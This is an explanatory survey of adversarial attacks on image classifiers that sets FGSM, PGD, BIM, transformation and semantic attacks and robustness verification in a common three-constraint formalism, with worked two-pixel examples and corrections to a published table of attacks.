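# Comparing adversarial attacks on image classifiers within a common formalism

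## Adversarial examples and the terms used to compare attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice, yet the model assigns the image to another class. An adversarial attack is the procedure that computes the alteration. Researchers have published dozens of attacks on image classifiers. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of such attacks, that each new attack outperforms its predecessors in its inventors' own experiments, and that those experiments differ from paper to paper.

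The idea of adversarial examples is older than the deep networks people now associate with it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email. In 2013, two groups independently found that gradients make such inputs easy to compute. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and altered photographs so that the image classifier AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, evaded detectors of malicious PDF files.

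Random noise is much less effective than adversarial perturbations at causing misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, to images of handwritten digits. People could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, and an attack is a way of finding that direction.

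### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. Each number is usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so the smallest step they can record on this scale is 1/255.

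From this list, x, the network computes one raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It preserves their order, so it doesn't change the prediction.

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in x. In the notation of *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), the altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if its largest logit belongs to a class other than the true label y and every number in x + δ lies between 0 and 1. The second condition is needed because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white.

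Most attacks use the input gradient to choose δ. This gradient has one entry for each number in the image, which gives the rate at which some output of the model changes with that number. The output can be a logit, a difference between two logits, or a loss, meaning a function that grows or shrinks as the prediction gets worse. Training also uses gradients, but to change the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack changes the image and leaves the weights alone. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient, and a single backward pass through the network gives the input gradient for every pixel.

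*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image can greatly change a classifier's output. The model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker changes every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no value changes by more than ε. The paper used ε = 0.007 to fool GoogLeNet, a network for large photographs. With that ε and m = 0.01, the score rises by 0.00014 for an image with two pixel values, and by about 10.5 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

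Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The success of their attack is evidence for this, but the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) found no explanation of adversarial examples that everyone accepts.

### A two-pixel classifier

The smallest useful case has two grey pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), and two classes, A and B. Let the logit of A be 4x₁ and the logit of B be 3x₂. Their difference is the score

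g(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂.

At the starting image, the logits for A and B are 2 and 1.5, so g = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the prediction is A. The prediction changes to B when g falls below 0. Biggio and colleagues describe their classifiers the same way, with a continuous score and a label that changes when the score crosses zero.

For a linear score, the gradient is the vector of weights, here (4, −3), and is the same at every point. Darkening the first pixel by 0.01 lowers g by 0.04, and brightening the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.03. An attack on this classifier must find a δ = (δ₁, δ₂) that takes g below 0 while keeping both pixels between 0 and 1. In a real network the gradient changes with the image, so most attacks recompute it many times. With two pixels and fixed weights, one can check every step by hand.

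### Measuring a perturbation

"Small" needs a definition, and four are in common use. Each is a norm, a rule that turns the list δ into a single number:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that are not zero, so it gives the number of values changed.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

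ℓ1 and ℓ2 come from one formula, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p set to 1 or 2. ℓ∞ is what the formula approaches as p grows. ℓ0 is a norm only by courtesy, since it is a plain count. Here are two perturbations of a three-pixel image under all four:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

The perturbation in the top row is smaller by three of the measures but larger by ℓ∞, so an attack built for one norm will produce perturbations that score poorly under another. ℓ0 and ℓ1 favour sparse perturbations, which change few pixels, perhaps by a lot, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ allow dense ones that change nearly the whole image. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the four perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, but they rely on earlier work that found such norms a reasonable approximation.

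The budget ε is the largest perturbation an attack may use. A common choice under ℓ∞ is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to eight brightness levels.

Even when papers use the same norm, their conventions vary. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 counts a colour pixel once if any of its three channels has changed, whereas counting each changed channel separately could give 3 for the same pixel. Szegedy and colleagues reported "distortion", which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, or by 28 for their 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A distortion of 0.058 on these images is an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6, so listing distortions and ℓ2 norms in the same column would be badly misleading.

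### The attacker's goal, access and queries

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict one particular wrong class chosen beforehand. In the two-pixel example, the two goals coincide because B is the only wrong class. With a thousand classes, they differ greatly, and the result of a targeted attack depends on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

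In older security research, a "targeted" attack is aimed at particular inputs or a particular user, whatever error results. Biggio and Roli keep that sense and call an attack that aims for a chosen wrong class "error-specific". Most work on images calls this second kind of attack "targeted".

Comparing attacks also requires specifying the attacker's access to the model. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025), a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more loosely, for an attacker who knows the architecture but may know only some of the other details, such as the parameters or gradients. For attacks on images, the practical test is whether the attacker can compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker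 cannot, and sees only the model's output, which may be the scores or just the predicted class, depending on the setting.

A query is one pass through the model, either forward to get an output or backward to get a gradient. An attack that computes one gradient per step uses two queries per step, one forward and one backward. A black-box attack uses only forward passes. Running the gradient attack for 1,000 steps therefore takes 2,000 queries, twice as many as a black-box attack reported at 1,000 queries.

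### Why published results cannot be set side by side

The distortion an attack needs depends partly on the model. Szegedy and colleagues ran one attack on several classifiers of the same handwritten digits and measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. It was 0.058 for a small two-layer network and 0.14 for a linear classifier with very strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps its weights small. Judged by distortion alone, the same attack would look less than half as good on the linear classifier.

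An attack's success rate depends heavily on its budget. *SDM* (2026) tests PGD, a standard gradient attack, against the same defence at several ℓ∞ budgets. PGD succeeded on 31.53% of images at 4/255 and on 99.43% at 24/255. A success rate is therefore almost uninformative without its budget, and two attacks cannot be ranked by rates measured at different budgets.

Agreeing on one budget is not enough either, because rankings can change with the budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models at a single reference budget. Scionis and colleagues took models from it and varied that budget. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. These are rankings of defences, but rankings of attacks can change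 for the same reason, since one method can be ahead at small perturbations and behind at large ones.

Cinà and colleagues point out that limiting every attack to the same number of steps is not a fair way to equalize computing effort, because some attacks restart several times from new starting points or tune their own settings as they run, and so make many queries in what is counted as one step. Their benchmark wraps the model in a query counter and stops each attack at 2,000 queries.

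Papers also differ in how they measure success. Some report the share of images fooled within a budget, and others report the median size of the perturbation needed. The share depends on whether images the model already misclassified count as successes. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 45 of those, the rate is 55% (55 of 100) when the ten original errors are counted and 50% (45 of 90) when they are left out.

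An attack's measured strength can depend on which library implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) warns that public libraries often contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the originals. For example, APGD, a self-tuning relative of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1 in one library and 26% in another. A score of 100% would mean that, for every image, the attack matched the smallest perturbation found by any tested attack. The low-scoring version restarted five times by default instead of once, and ran out of queries before it had tried smaller perturbation budgets.

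*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers on transfer attacks, which are black-box attacks that compute a perturbation on a substitute model and then try it on the target model. The review found that this research, too, lacks a standard framework for evaluating attacks.

A fair comparison must therefore hold the model, norm, budget, queries, measure and code constant. It also needs a common way to describe the goal of each attack, which Dreossi and colleagues express as three constraints on the altered image.

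### Three families of attack

Gradient attacks follow the input gradient to make the model as wrong as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Optimisation attacks use a numerical solver to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Search attacks try candidate images, or enumerate them systematically, without using the model's true gradient.

The categories of gradient, optimisation and search attacks overlap. Most optimisation attacks use gradients because their solvers need them, and a gradient attack solves an optimisation problem with the budget as the constraint. Sources therefore classify the same attack differently. NIST discusses the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, under optimisation-based methods, while Serban and colleagues place it under "sensitivity analysis", separate from optimisation.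 Serban and colleagues classify ZOO as an optimisation attack, but it fits just as well among the search attacks because it estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone, without access to the true gradient.

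## One definition that covers many attacks

The three constraints come from formal verification, a branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and hardware. Verification checks whether a system meets a specification of correct behaviour in a given environment. Dreossi and colleagues treat an attack on a neural network as a verification problem in which the model is the system, the attacker is the environment and robustness is the specification. An adversarial example is then a counterexample, an input the attacker can supply that makes the model violate the specification.

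### The three constraints

Write x* for the altered version of an image x. For most attacks x* is simply x + δ, but some attacks change an image without adding anything to its pixels. The attacker must find an x* that meets three conditions:

- Admissibility: x* belongs to the set of inputs the attacker may submit.
- Distance: x* lies within α of x, according to some measure μ.
- Target behaviour: the model's behaviour changes in the way the attacker wants, by at least β.

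The measure μ can be a norm or another non-negative function of two inputs, such as a divergence. Admissibility often means only that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, but it can be much stricter. For example, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) uses a mask to confine the perturbation to chosen pixels, such as the glasses in a photograph of a face.

The two-pixel classifier, which predicts A until g = 4x₁ − 3x₂ falls below 0, illustrates the three conditions. With ℓ∞ distance from the image (0.5, 0.5) and α = 0.05, the attacker's best move is to darken the first pixel and brighten the second by 0.05 each, which lowers g from 0.5 to 0.15. The prediction stays A, so no x* meets all three conditions. With α = 0.08, changing each pixel by 0.08 instead gives x* = (0.42, 0.58) and g = −0.06, so the attack succeeds.

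So far this is a yes-or-no question about given values of α and β, but most attacks solve one of two optimisation versions. An attacker can minimise α to find the smallest distance at which the target behaviour is possible. In the example this is just over 0.5/7, or about 0.071. Or the attacker can fix α and maximise β. If β measures how far g falls below zero, the largest β at α = 0.08 is 0.06.

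### Four attacks in the same terms

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation δ that makes the model predict a chosen class k. Admissibility requires every value of x + δ to lie between 0 and 1, the distance constraint is ‖δ‖₂ ≤ α, and the target behaviour is f(x + δ) = k, where f(x) is the class the model predicts for x. The attacker minimises α. The parameter β is not needed, because the prediction either is k or isn't. Szegedy and colleagues could solve this problem only approximately, by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex. A neural network's loss generally isn't, so their attack can return a perturbation that meets all three constraints but is larger than necessary.

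*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) fixes a set S of allowed perturbations, such as all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The attacker looks for the δ in S that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y), where y is the true label. In the common notation, the distance constraint is δ ∈ S, the target behaviour is L(x + δ, y) ≥ β, and the attacker maximises β. Dreossi and colleagues give the admissible set as all real vectors, so anyone applying the definition to images has to restore the pixel limits of 0 and 1.

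A correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker has two candidate images. On the first, the model gives the true class 0.40 and some other class 0.45, so it is wrong, with a loss of 0.92. On the second, it gives the true class 0.30 and spreads the remaining 0.70 evenly, about 0.08 per class, so it is right, but the loss is 1.20. An attack that maximised cross-entropy alone would choose the second image and fail. With ten classes, only a loss above ln 10, about 2.30, guarantees an error, because p is then below one tenth and some other class must have a higher probability.

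Szegedy's and Mądry's formulations both concern a single digital image. Such adversarial examples often stop working when the camera angle or the lighting changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore optimise over a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of brightness and added noise. With E for the average over T, their attack translates as follows:

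- Admissibility: every value of x* lies between 0 and 1.
- Distance: E[d(t(x*), t(x))] ≤ ε, where d measures the difference between the two images after transformation.
- Target behaviour: E[log P(k | t(x*))] ≥ β, where P is the probability the model gives to the target class k.

The attacker maximises β. A transformation can be a full 3D rendering, where x is the colour pattern on an object and t(x) is a picture of the object from some viewpoint. The attack samples new transformations at each step and computes the gradient through them. On 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes, the classifier chose the target class for an average of 96.4% of the transformed views. For 200 adversarial textures on 3D models of ten objects, the average was 83.4%. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs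 and a turtle in 2. Because the constraint applies to an average, an object can satisfy it and still fail from some angles.

A semantic attack changes a description of the scene. The description θ might list the position and colour of a car, the lighting and the camera angle, and a renderer R turns it into an image R(θ). Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, look for the smallest change π to the description that alters the prediction:

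minimise ν(π) subject to f(R(θ + π)) ≠ f(R(θ)),

where ν is a norm on scene descriptions. The admissible images are those the renderer can produce, the distance constraint is ν(π) ≤ α, and the target behaviour is f(x*) ≠ f(x). If the renderer is differentiable, an existing pixel attack needs only small changes. One replaces δ with π and x + δ with θ + π, then uses the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the renderer to the scene description.

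Distance is the weak point of this translation. A norm on scene descriptions adds a shift in position to a change in colour as though both had the same unit, and Jain and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether one function can measure the distance between scenes. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes road scenes with 14 numbers. Its distance counts mismatches among the four numbers for the background and the car models, and adds the Euclidean distance for the other ten. Two pictures with the same background and cars in slightly different positions are 0.48 apart. A third picture, with a different background and car model, is 2.0 from the first. By this measure, replacing a car with a nearly identical model counts as much as replacing a desert with a forest.

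The target behaviour can also be that of a whole system containing the classifier. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) studies an automatic emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. An altered scene counts as adversarial only if the whole system violates its specification, for example by letting the distance to an obstacle fall below 2 metres. A 2018 paper on semantic attacks by Dreossi and colleagues shows two misclassified images from this system. The other car is too far away to be a hazard in the first image, but in the second it is close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, so the error could cause a violation. Both images would count as successes for an attack on the classifier alone.

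### The table of attacks, and two mistakes in it

Dreossi and colleagues sort 19 papers into rows by the constraints they use. The version below labels each row with its kind of method and moves the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to the row for largest-loss attacks, next to PGD.

| Kind of method | Altered image | Distance constraint | Target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attacks | x* = x + δ | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ α | f(x*) = k |
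| Untargeted attacks | x* = x + δ | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ α | f(x*) ≠ f(x) |
| Largest-loss attacks (FGSM, PGD) | x* = x + δ | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | L(x*, y) ≥ β |
| Attacks over transformations | x* = x + δ | average distance after transformation ≤ ε | average log-probability of k ≥ β |
| Verification | x* = x + δ | x* lies in a region around x | the output leaves the acceptable set |
| Transfer attacks | x* = x + δ | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ α | a substitute model errs, and the error carries over to the target model |
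| Testing by disagreement (DeepXplore) | any valid image | x* is x with a meaningful change, such as in brightness | models that agreed on x disagree on x*, and x* activates many neurons |
| Semantic attacks | x* = R(s*), for a scene description s* | a distance between scene descriptions | the whole system violates its specification |

The row for transfer attacks includes model extraction, in which the attacker queries a model to build a copy of it. Extraction fits poorly there because it can succeed without causing any misclassification.

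The original table lists the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues as targeted, whereas the text of the same paper calls it non-targeted. The text is right. FGSM computes

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ here stands for the model's weights, J is the training loss and y is the correct label. This raises the loss for the correct label and has no preference among the wrong ones. Goodfellow and colleagues describe y as the "targets associated with x", meaning the labels used in training, and this wording may have caused the mix-up. Correcting it would put FGSM in the untargeted row, but it fits better with the largest-loss attacks, because it works within a fixed ε and never checks whether the prediction has changed. Mądry and colleagues likewise interpret it as a one-step attempt to maximise the loss.

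The semantic row has a different problem, a reversed inequality. The attacker there wants a diverse set of adversarial scenes, so Dreossi and colleagues have the attacker maximise α while keeping any two scenes at most α apart. But raising α only makes that condition easier to meet, and even a set of identical scenes satisfies it for every α. Any two scenes should instead be at least α apart. The 2018 paper on data augmentation supports this reading, because its distance is larger when two pictures look more different. The pairwise distances between its three road pictures are 0.48, 2.0 and 2.48. With the corrected constraint, the largest α for all three is 0.48, and dropping one of the two similar pictures raises it to 2.0 or 2.48. The definition's two optimisation versions also omit maximising α, since they cover only the smallest α and the largest β.

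### Loss against perturbation size

Cinà and colleagues describe the same attacks as a trade-off between minimizing the loss L(x + δ, y) and minimizing the size ‖δ‖ₚ, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. Their loss has the opposite sign to Mądry's, so it is large when the model is right and small when it is wrong. The two-pixel classifier's score g does the same if A is the correct class.

The two objectives conflict. In the two-pixel example, the lowest score the attacker can reach with an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε is 0.5 − 7ε (up to ε = 0.5, where both pixels hit their limits). The points on this line are the best available compromises, and a lower score on it always requires a larger perturbation. A fixed-budget attack fixes ε in advance and minimises the loss. A minimum-norm attack fixes the loss at the value where the prediction changes and minimises the perturbation size. In terms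 of the three constraints, fixed-budget attacks hold α fixed and maximise β, and minimum-norm attacks hold the target behaviour fixed and minimise α. The formulations of Mądry and Athalye are fixed-budget, and those of Szegedy and Jain are minimum-norm.

An attacker can also combine the objectives in a weighted sum. In practice, Athalye and colleagues maximised the average log-probability of the target class minus λ times the average distance. Their computation therefore never used the budget ε from their formal problem, and λ controlled the trade-off indirectly.

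Minimizing a weighted sum can miss the smallest successful perturbation, which is the goal of a minimum-norm attack. In the two-pixel example, the perturbation's size plus c times the score is ε + c(0.5 − 7ε). This sum rises with ε if c is below 1/7, so the best choice is no perturbation, and if c is above 1/7 it falls until the pixels reach their limits at ε = 0.5. No value of c singles out the smallest successful perturbation, at about 0.071. Replacing the score with a loss that stops falling once the prediction has changed avoids this problem, because enlarging the perturbation past that point only increases the sum.

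### When one kind of attack answers for the other

If a minimum-norm attack finds the exact size d of the smallest successful perturbation for an image, we also know that a fixed-budget attack can succeed at every budget ε of at least d and at no smaller one. Conversely, we can use an exact fixed-budget attack to find d, since d is the smallest budget at which it succeeds. A larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, so the attacker can narrow down d by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Eight runs reduce a range from 0 to 1 to a width of 1/256, about one brightness level.

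This works only if both attacks use the same norm and the same test of success, and if both find the true optimum. Real attacks often fail to find it. A fixed-budget attack may find an adversarial example at 4/255 and none at 8/255, even though the first example is also within the larger budget. Attacks that maximise cross-entropy can also break the condition about success, as the example with ten classes showed. Also, d does not determine how large the loss can become at a given budget. Finding that would require solving the minimum-norm problem for every level of loss.

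In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues use the relation to calculate the success rate at ε as the share of images whose minimum distance d is at most ε. If five images have distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12, the success rate is 60% at 8/255 (about 0.031) and 80% at 16/255 (about 0.063), and the median distance is 0.03. One minimum-norm run per image therefore gives the whole robustness curve, which is the share of images still classified correctly at each budget. A fixed-budget attack normally needs a separate run for each point on the curve.

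### Finding one bad input and ruling out all of them

An attack shows that some bad input exists, whereas verification shows that none does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) writes the property to prove as

for all x* with ‖x* − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, the model predicts the same class for x* as for x.

One adversarial example is enough to refute this statement. A failed attack does not prove it, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. In the two-pixel case with α = 0.05, the calculation that g cannot fall below 0.15 is a proof because it covers every allowed perturbation. Testing a thousand random perturbations would not prove the statement, even if the prediction stayed at A every time.

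A successful attack gives an upper bound on d, the size of the smallest successful perturbation, and a verifier's proof of robustness gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds at 0.08 and a verifier proves robustness at 0.05, d lies between 0.05 and 0.08.

The text and the table in Dreossi and colleagues' paper also differ on the target behaviour for verification. The text gives it as "for all x*, f(x*) = f(x)", which cannot be a condition on one particular x*. The table gives the opposite condition, that the output leaves the acceptable set. The table's version works because verification then means proving that the three constraints have no solution.

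*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, so verifiers either approximate or use much more computation. *FAME* (2026) explains that an approximate verifier can be conservative, meaning that the original property holds whenever the verifier's proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the model may still be robust, so a failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack.

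Definitions from 2025 and 2026 keep the "for all" but usually merge the admissibility and distance constraints. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) requires every input in one set to produce an output in another, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses one condition on inputs and one on outputs. Merging the constraints loses little, because the boundary between them was somewhat arbitrary. Mądry's set S, for example, could equally be the admissible set.

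The choice of reference label matters more. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* requires the logit of the true class to stay highest throughout the allowed region, while *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* requires only that the prediction not change. A model that consistently calls a cat a dog can therefore count as robust on that image only under the second definition. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) also requires correctness but takes a minimum-norm view. It defines robustness as the largest perturbation a model can withstand while still classifying correctly, which is d from the defender's side.

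All of these definitions are local, meaning that each concerns the neighbourhood of one image. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) verifies groups of these neighbourhoods together. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) instead proposes a global, probabilistic property, which requires the probability of a violation for a random pair of nearby inputs to stay below a set limit. It is meant for settings without an attacker, where a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. An attacker would search for those inputs, so a low probability of failure is weak protection against an attack.

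### What the constraints leave out

The three constraints define what counts as a successful attack, but not how the attacker searches for one. Methods with the same constraints are easier to compare because they attempt the same task, but methods that share a row in the table don't necessarily perform similarly.

Jain and colleagues found that such attacks can differ widely in how much they reduce a classifier's accuracy. They converted three pixel attacks into semantic ones and ran them against VGG-16, an image classifier, on rendered 3D objects. Accuracy fell from 98.6% on the unaltered images to 48.5% under the converted Carlini–Wagner attack, 52.9% under an iterative version of FGSM and 65.7% under a variant of PGD. Against another classifier, ResNet-50, iterative FGSM reduced accuracy the most. Jain and colleagues suggest that the choice of settings affects which attack is most effective.

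Sampling without gradients was competitive in the same experiment. Random rotations of up to 0.75 radians reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 58.2%, lower than the PGD variant did. Halton sampling, which spreads its samples more evenly, reduced accuracy over this range more than any of the three attacks. Accuracy depended heavily on the range. Jain and colleagues measured 96.9% accuracy on airplanes when they limited random rotations to 0.3 radians, compared with 87.6% for the wider range. The sampling methods had their own ranges, so these figures don't rank them against the gradient attacks at an equal α.

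The definition also doesn't limit how much searching the attacker does. The same three constraints apply whether the attacker can make ten queries or a million. One could add a limit Q on the number of queries, but it would be a different kind of condition. Anyone with the model can check the existing constraints from x and x* alone, whereas the number of queries depends on how the attacker found x*. The 2,000-query limit in *AttackBench* is therefore a rule of the benchmark, not part of the definition of an adversarial example. Dreossi and colleagues likewise describe the attacker's access to the model separately from the constraints.

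Mądry and colleagues compare this problem with cryptography, where a standard definition of security considers only attackers that run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For neural networks, they propose limiting the attacker's information to gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They conjecture that no such attacker will find a much higher loss than PGD does. In their experiments, PGD reached similar loss values when restarted from 100,000 random points around each of several images.

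## Gradient attacks that work within a fixed budget

FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), PGD and Auto-PGD (APGD) are closely related attacks, introduced in that order. Each looks for the δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y). A neural network's loss is too irregular to maximise exactly, so the attacks replace it with a linear approximation, for which a short formula gives the best perturbation. FGSM does this once, while the other three recompute the approximation after every step.

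### The steepest step under each norm

Let v be the gradient of the loss at the original image. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + v·δ,

where v·δ is the sum of the products vᵢδᵢ. The first term is fixed, so the attacker has to maximise v·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality limits how large it can get:

v·δ ≤ ‖v‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε‖v‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. As the textbook *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) notes, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, give the perturbation that reaches the limit:

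δᵢ = ε · sign(vᵢ) · (|vᵢ| / ‖v‖_q)^(1/(p−1)).

As p approaches infinity, the exponent approaches 0 and every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, so the step is ε times the sign of the gradient. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step is the gradient rescaled to length ε. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole budget goes to the pixel value whose gradient is largest in magnitude.

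In the two-pixel example, the attacker wants to lower the score g = 4x₁ − 3x₂ from 0.5 to below 0. If the loss is −g, its gradient is (−4, 3).

| Norm | Best step | Fall in the score | Budget at which the score reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−ε, ε) | 7ε | 0.5/7, about 0.071 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.8ε, 0.6ε) | 5ε | 0.1 |
| ℓ1 | (−ε, 0) | 4ε | 0.125 |

The budgets in the last column are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the ℓ∞ step as the strongest. At the threshold, the ℓ∞ step has an ℓ2 length of 0.101, slightly more than the ℓ2 step needs.

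As printed, Lyu and colleagues' ℓ1 formula omits the absolute value and the sign. Read literally, it would pick the second pixel in this example, because 3 is larger than −4, and the score would fall by only 3ε. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) shows that if several entries tie for the largest absolute value, the attacker can split the budget among them in any proportion.

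None of these steps accounts for the limits on pixel values. Under ℓ∞ this does little harm, because each pixel has its own budget and clipping values to [0, 1] afterwards still gives the best perturbation for a linear loss. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the pixels share one budget. If the first pixel were already black, the ℓ1 step would use the whole budget to darken it further and clipping would undo the change, even though brightening the second pixel would still lower the score.

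### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the ℓ∞ step once, at full length. In the two-pixel example, it moves in direction (−1, +1). As calculated earlier, this move fails at ε = 0.05, where the score is 0.15, and succeeds at ε = 0.08, where the score is −0.06. In the three-constraint definition, FGSM is a largest-loss attack, an attempt to maximise β in one linear step.

For a linear classifier with two classes, no ℓ∞ perturbation of the same size increases the loss more than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. They also tried FGSM on deep networks, where it only approximates the worst perturbation. At the same ε, one of these, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

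The approximation is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the step. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised-gradient step each come within order ε² of the highest possible loss under their respective norms. Halving a small budget therefore cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter. But the bound also depends on how sharply the loss curves, and a step that changes each pixel only slightly can be long overall. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so moving each by 8/255 gives a step with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

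Adding some curvature to the two-pixel classifier shows what can go wrong. Let its score be

h(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 50(x₂ − 0.5)².

At (0.5, 0.5), the score and its gradient are the same as before, so FGSM takes the same step. With ε = 0.12, the step ends at (0.38, 0.62). The linear approximation predicts a score of −0.34 there, but the true score is 0.38, because brightening the second pixel lowers the score only until the pixel reaches 0.53 and raises it after that.

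If the attack instead takes six steps of 0.02 and recomputes the gradient each time, the first pixel falls steadily to 0.38. The second goes to 0.52, then 0.54, then alternates between the two because the gradient changes sign at 0.53. After the sixth step the score is −0.02, so the attack succeeds within the same budget that FGSM failed with.

Real networks show the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, then attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. They found that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD.

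### Many steps: BIM and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which starts from the original image and repeats a small gradient-sign step. After each step, it clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. They moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, with ε measured in brightness levels. A budget of 8 levels therefore allows 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the allowed region. BIM has the same three constraints as FGSM and differs only in how it searches for δ.

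In the original experiment on ImageNet, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at a budget of 2 levels, but larger budgets barely reduced it further until ε reached 32. BIM was more effective than FGSM up to about 48 levels. At 128, FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero, but its perturbation also made the images unrecognisable to people.

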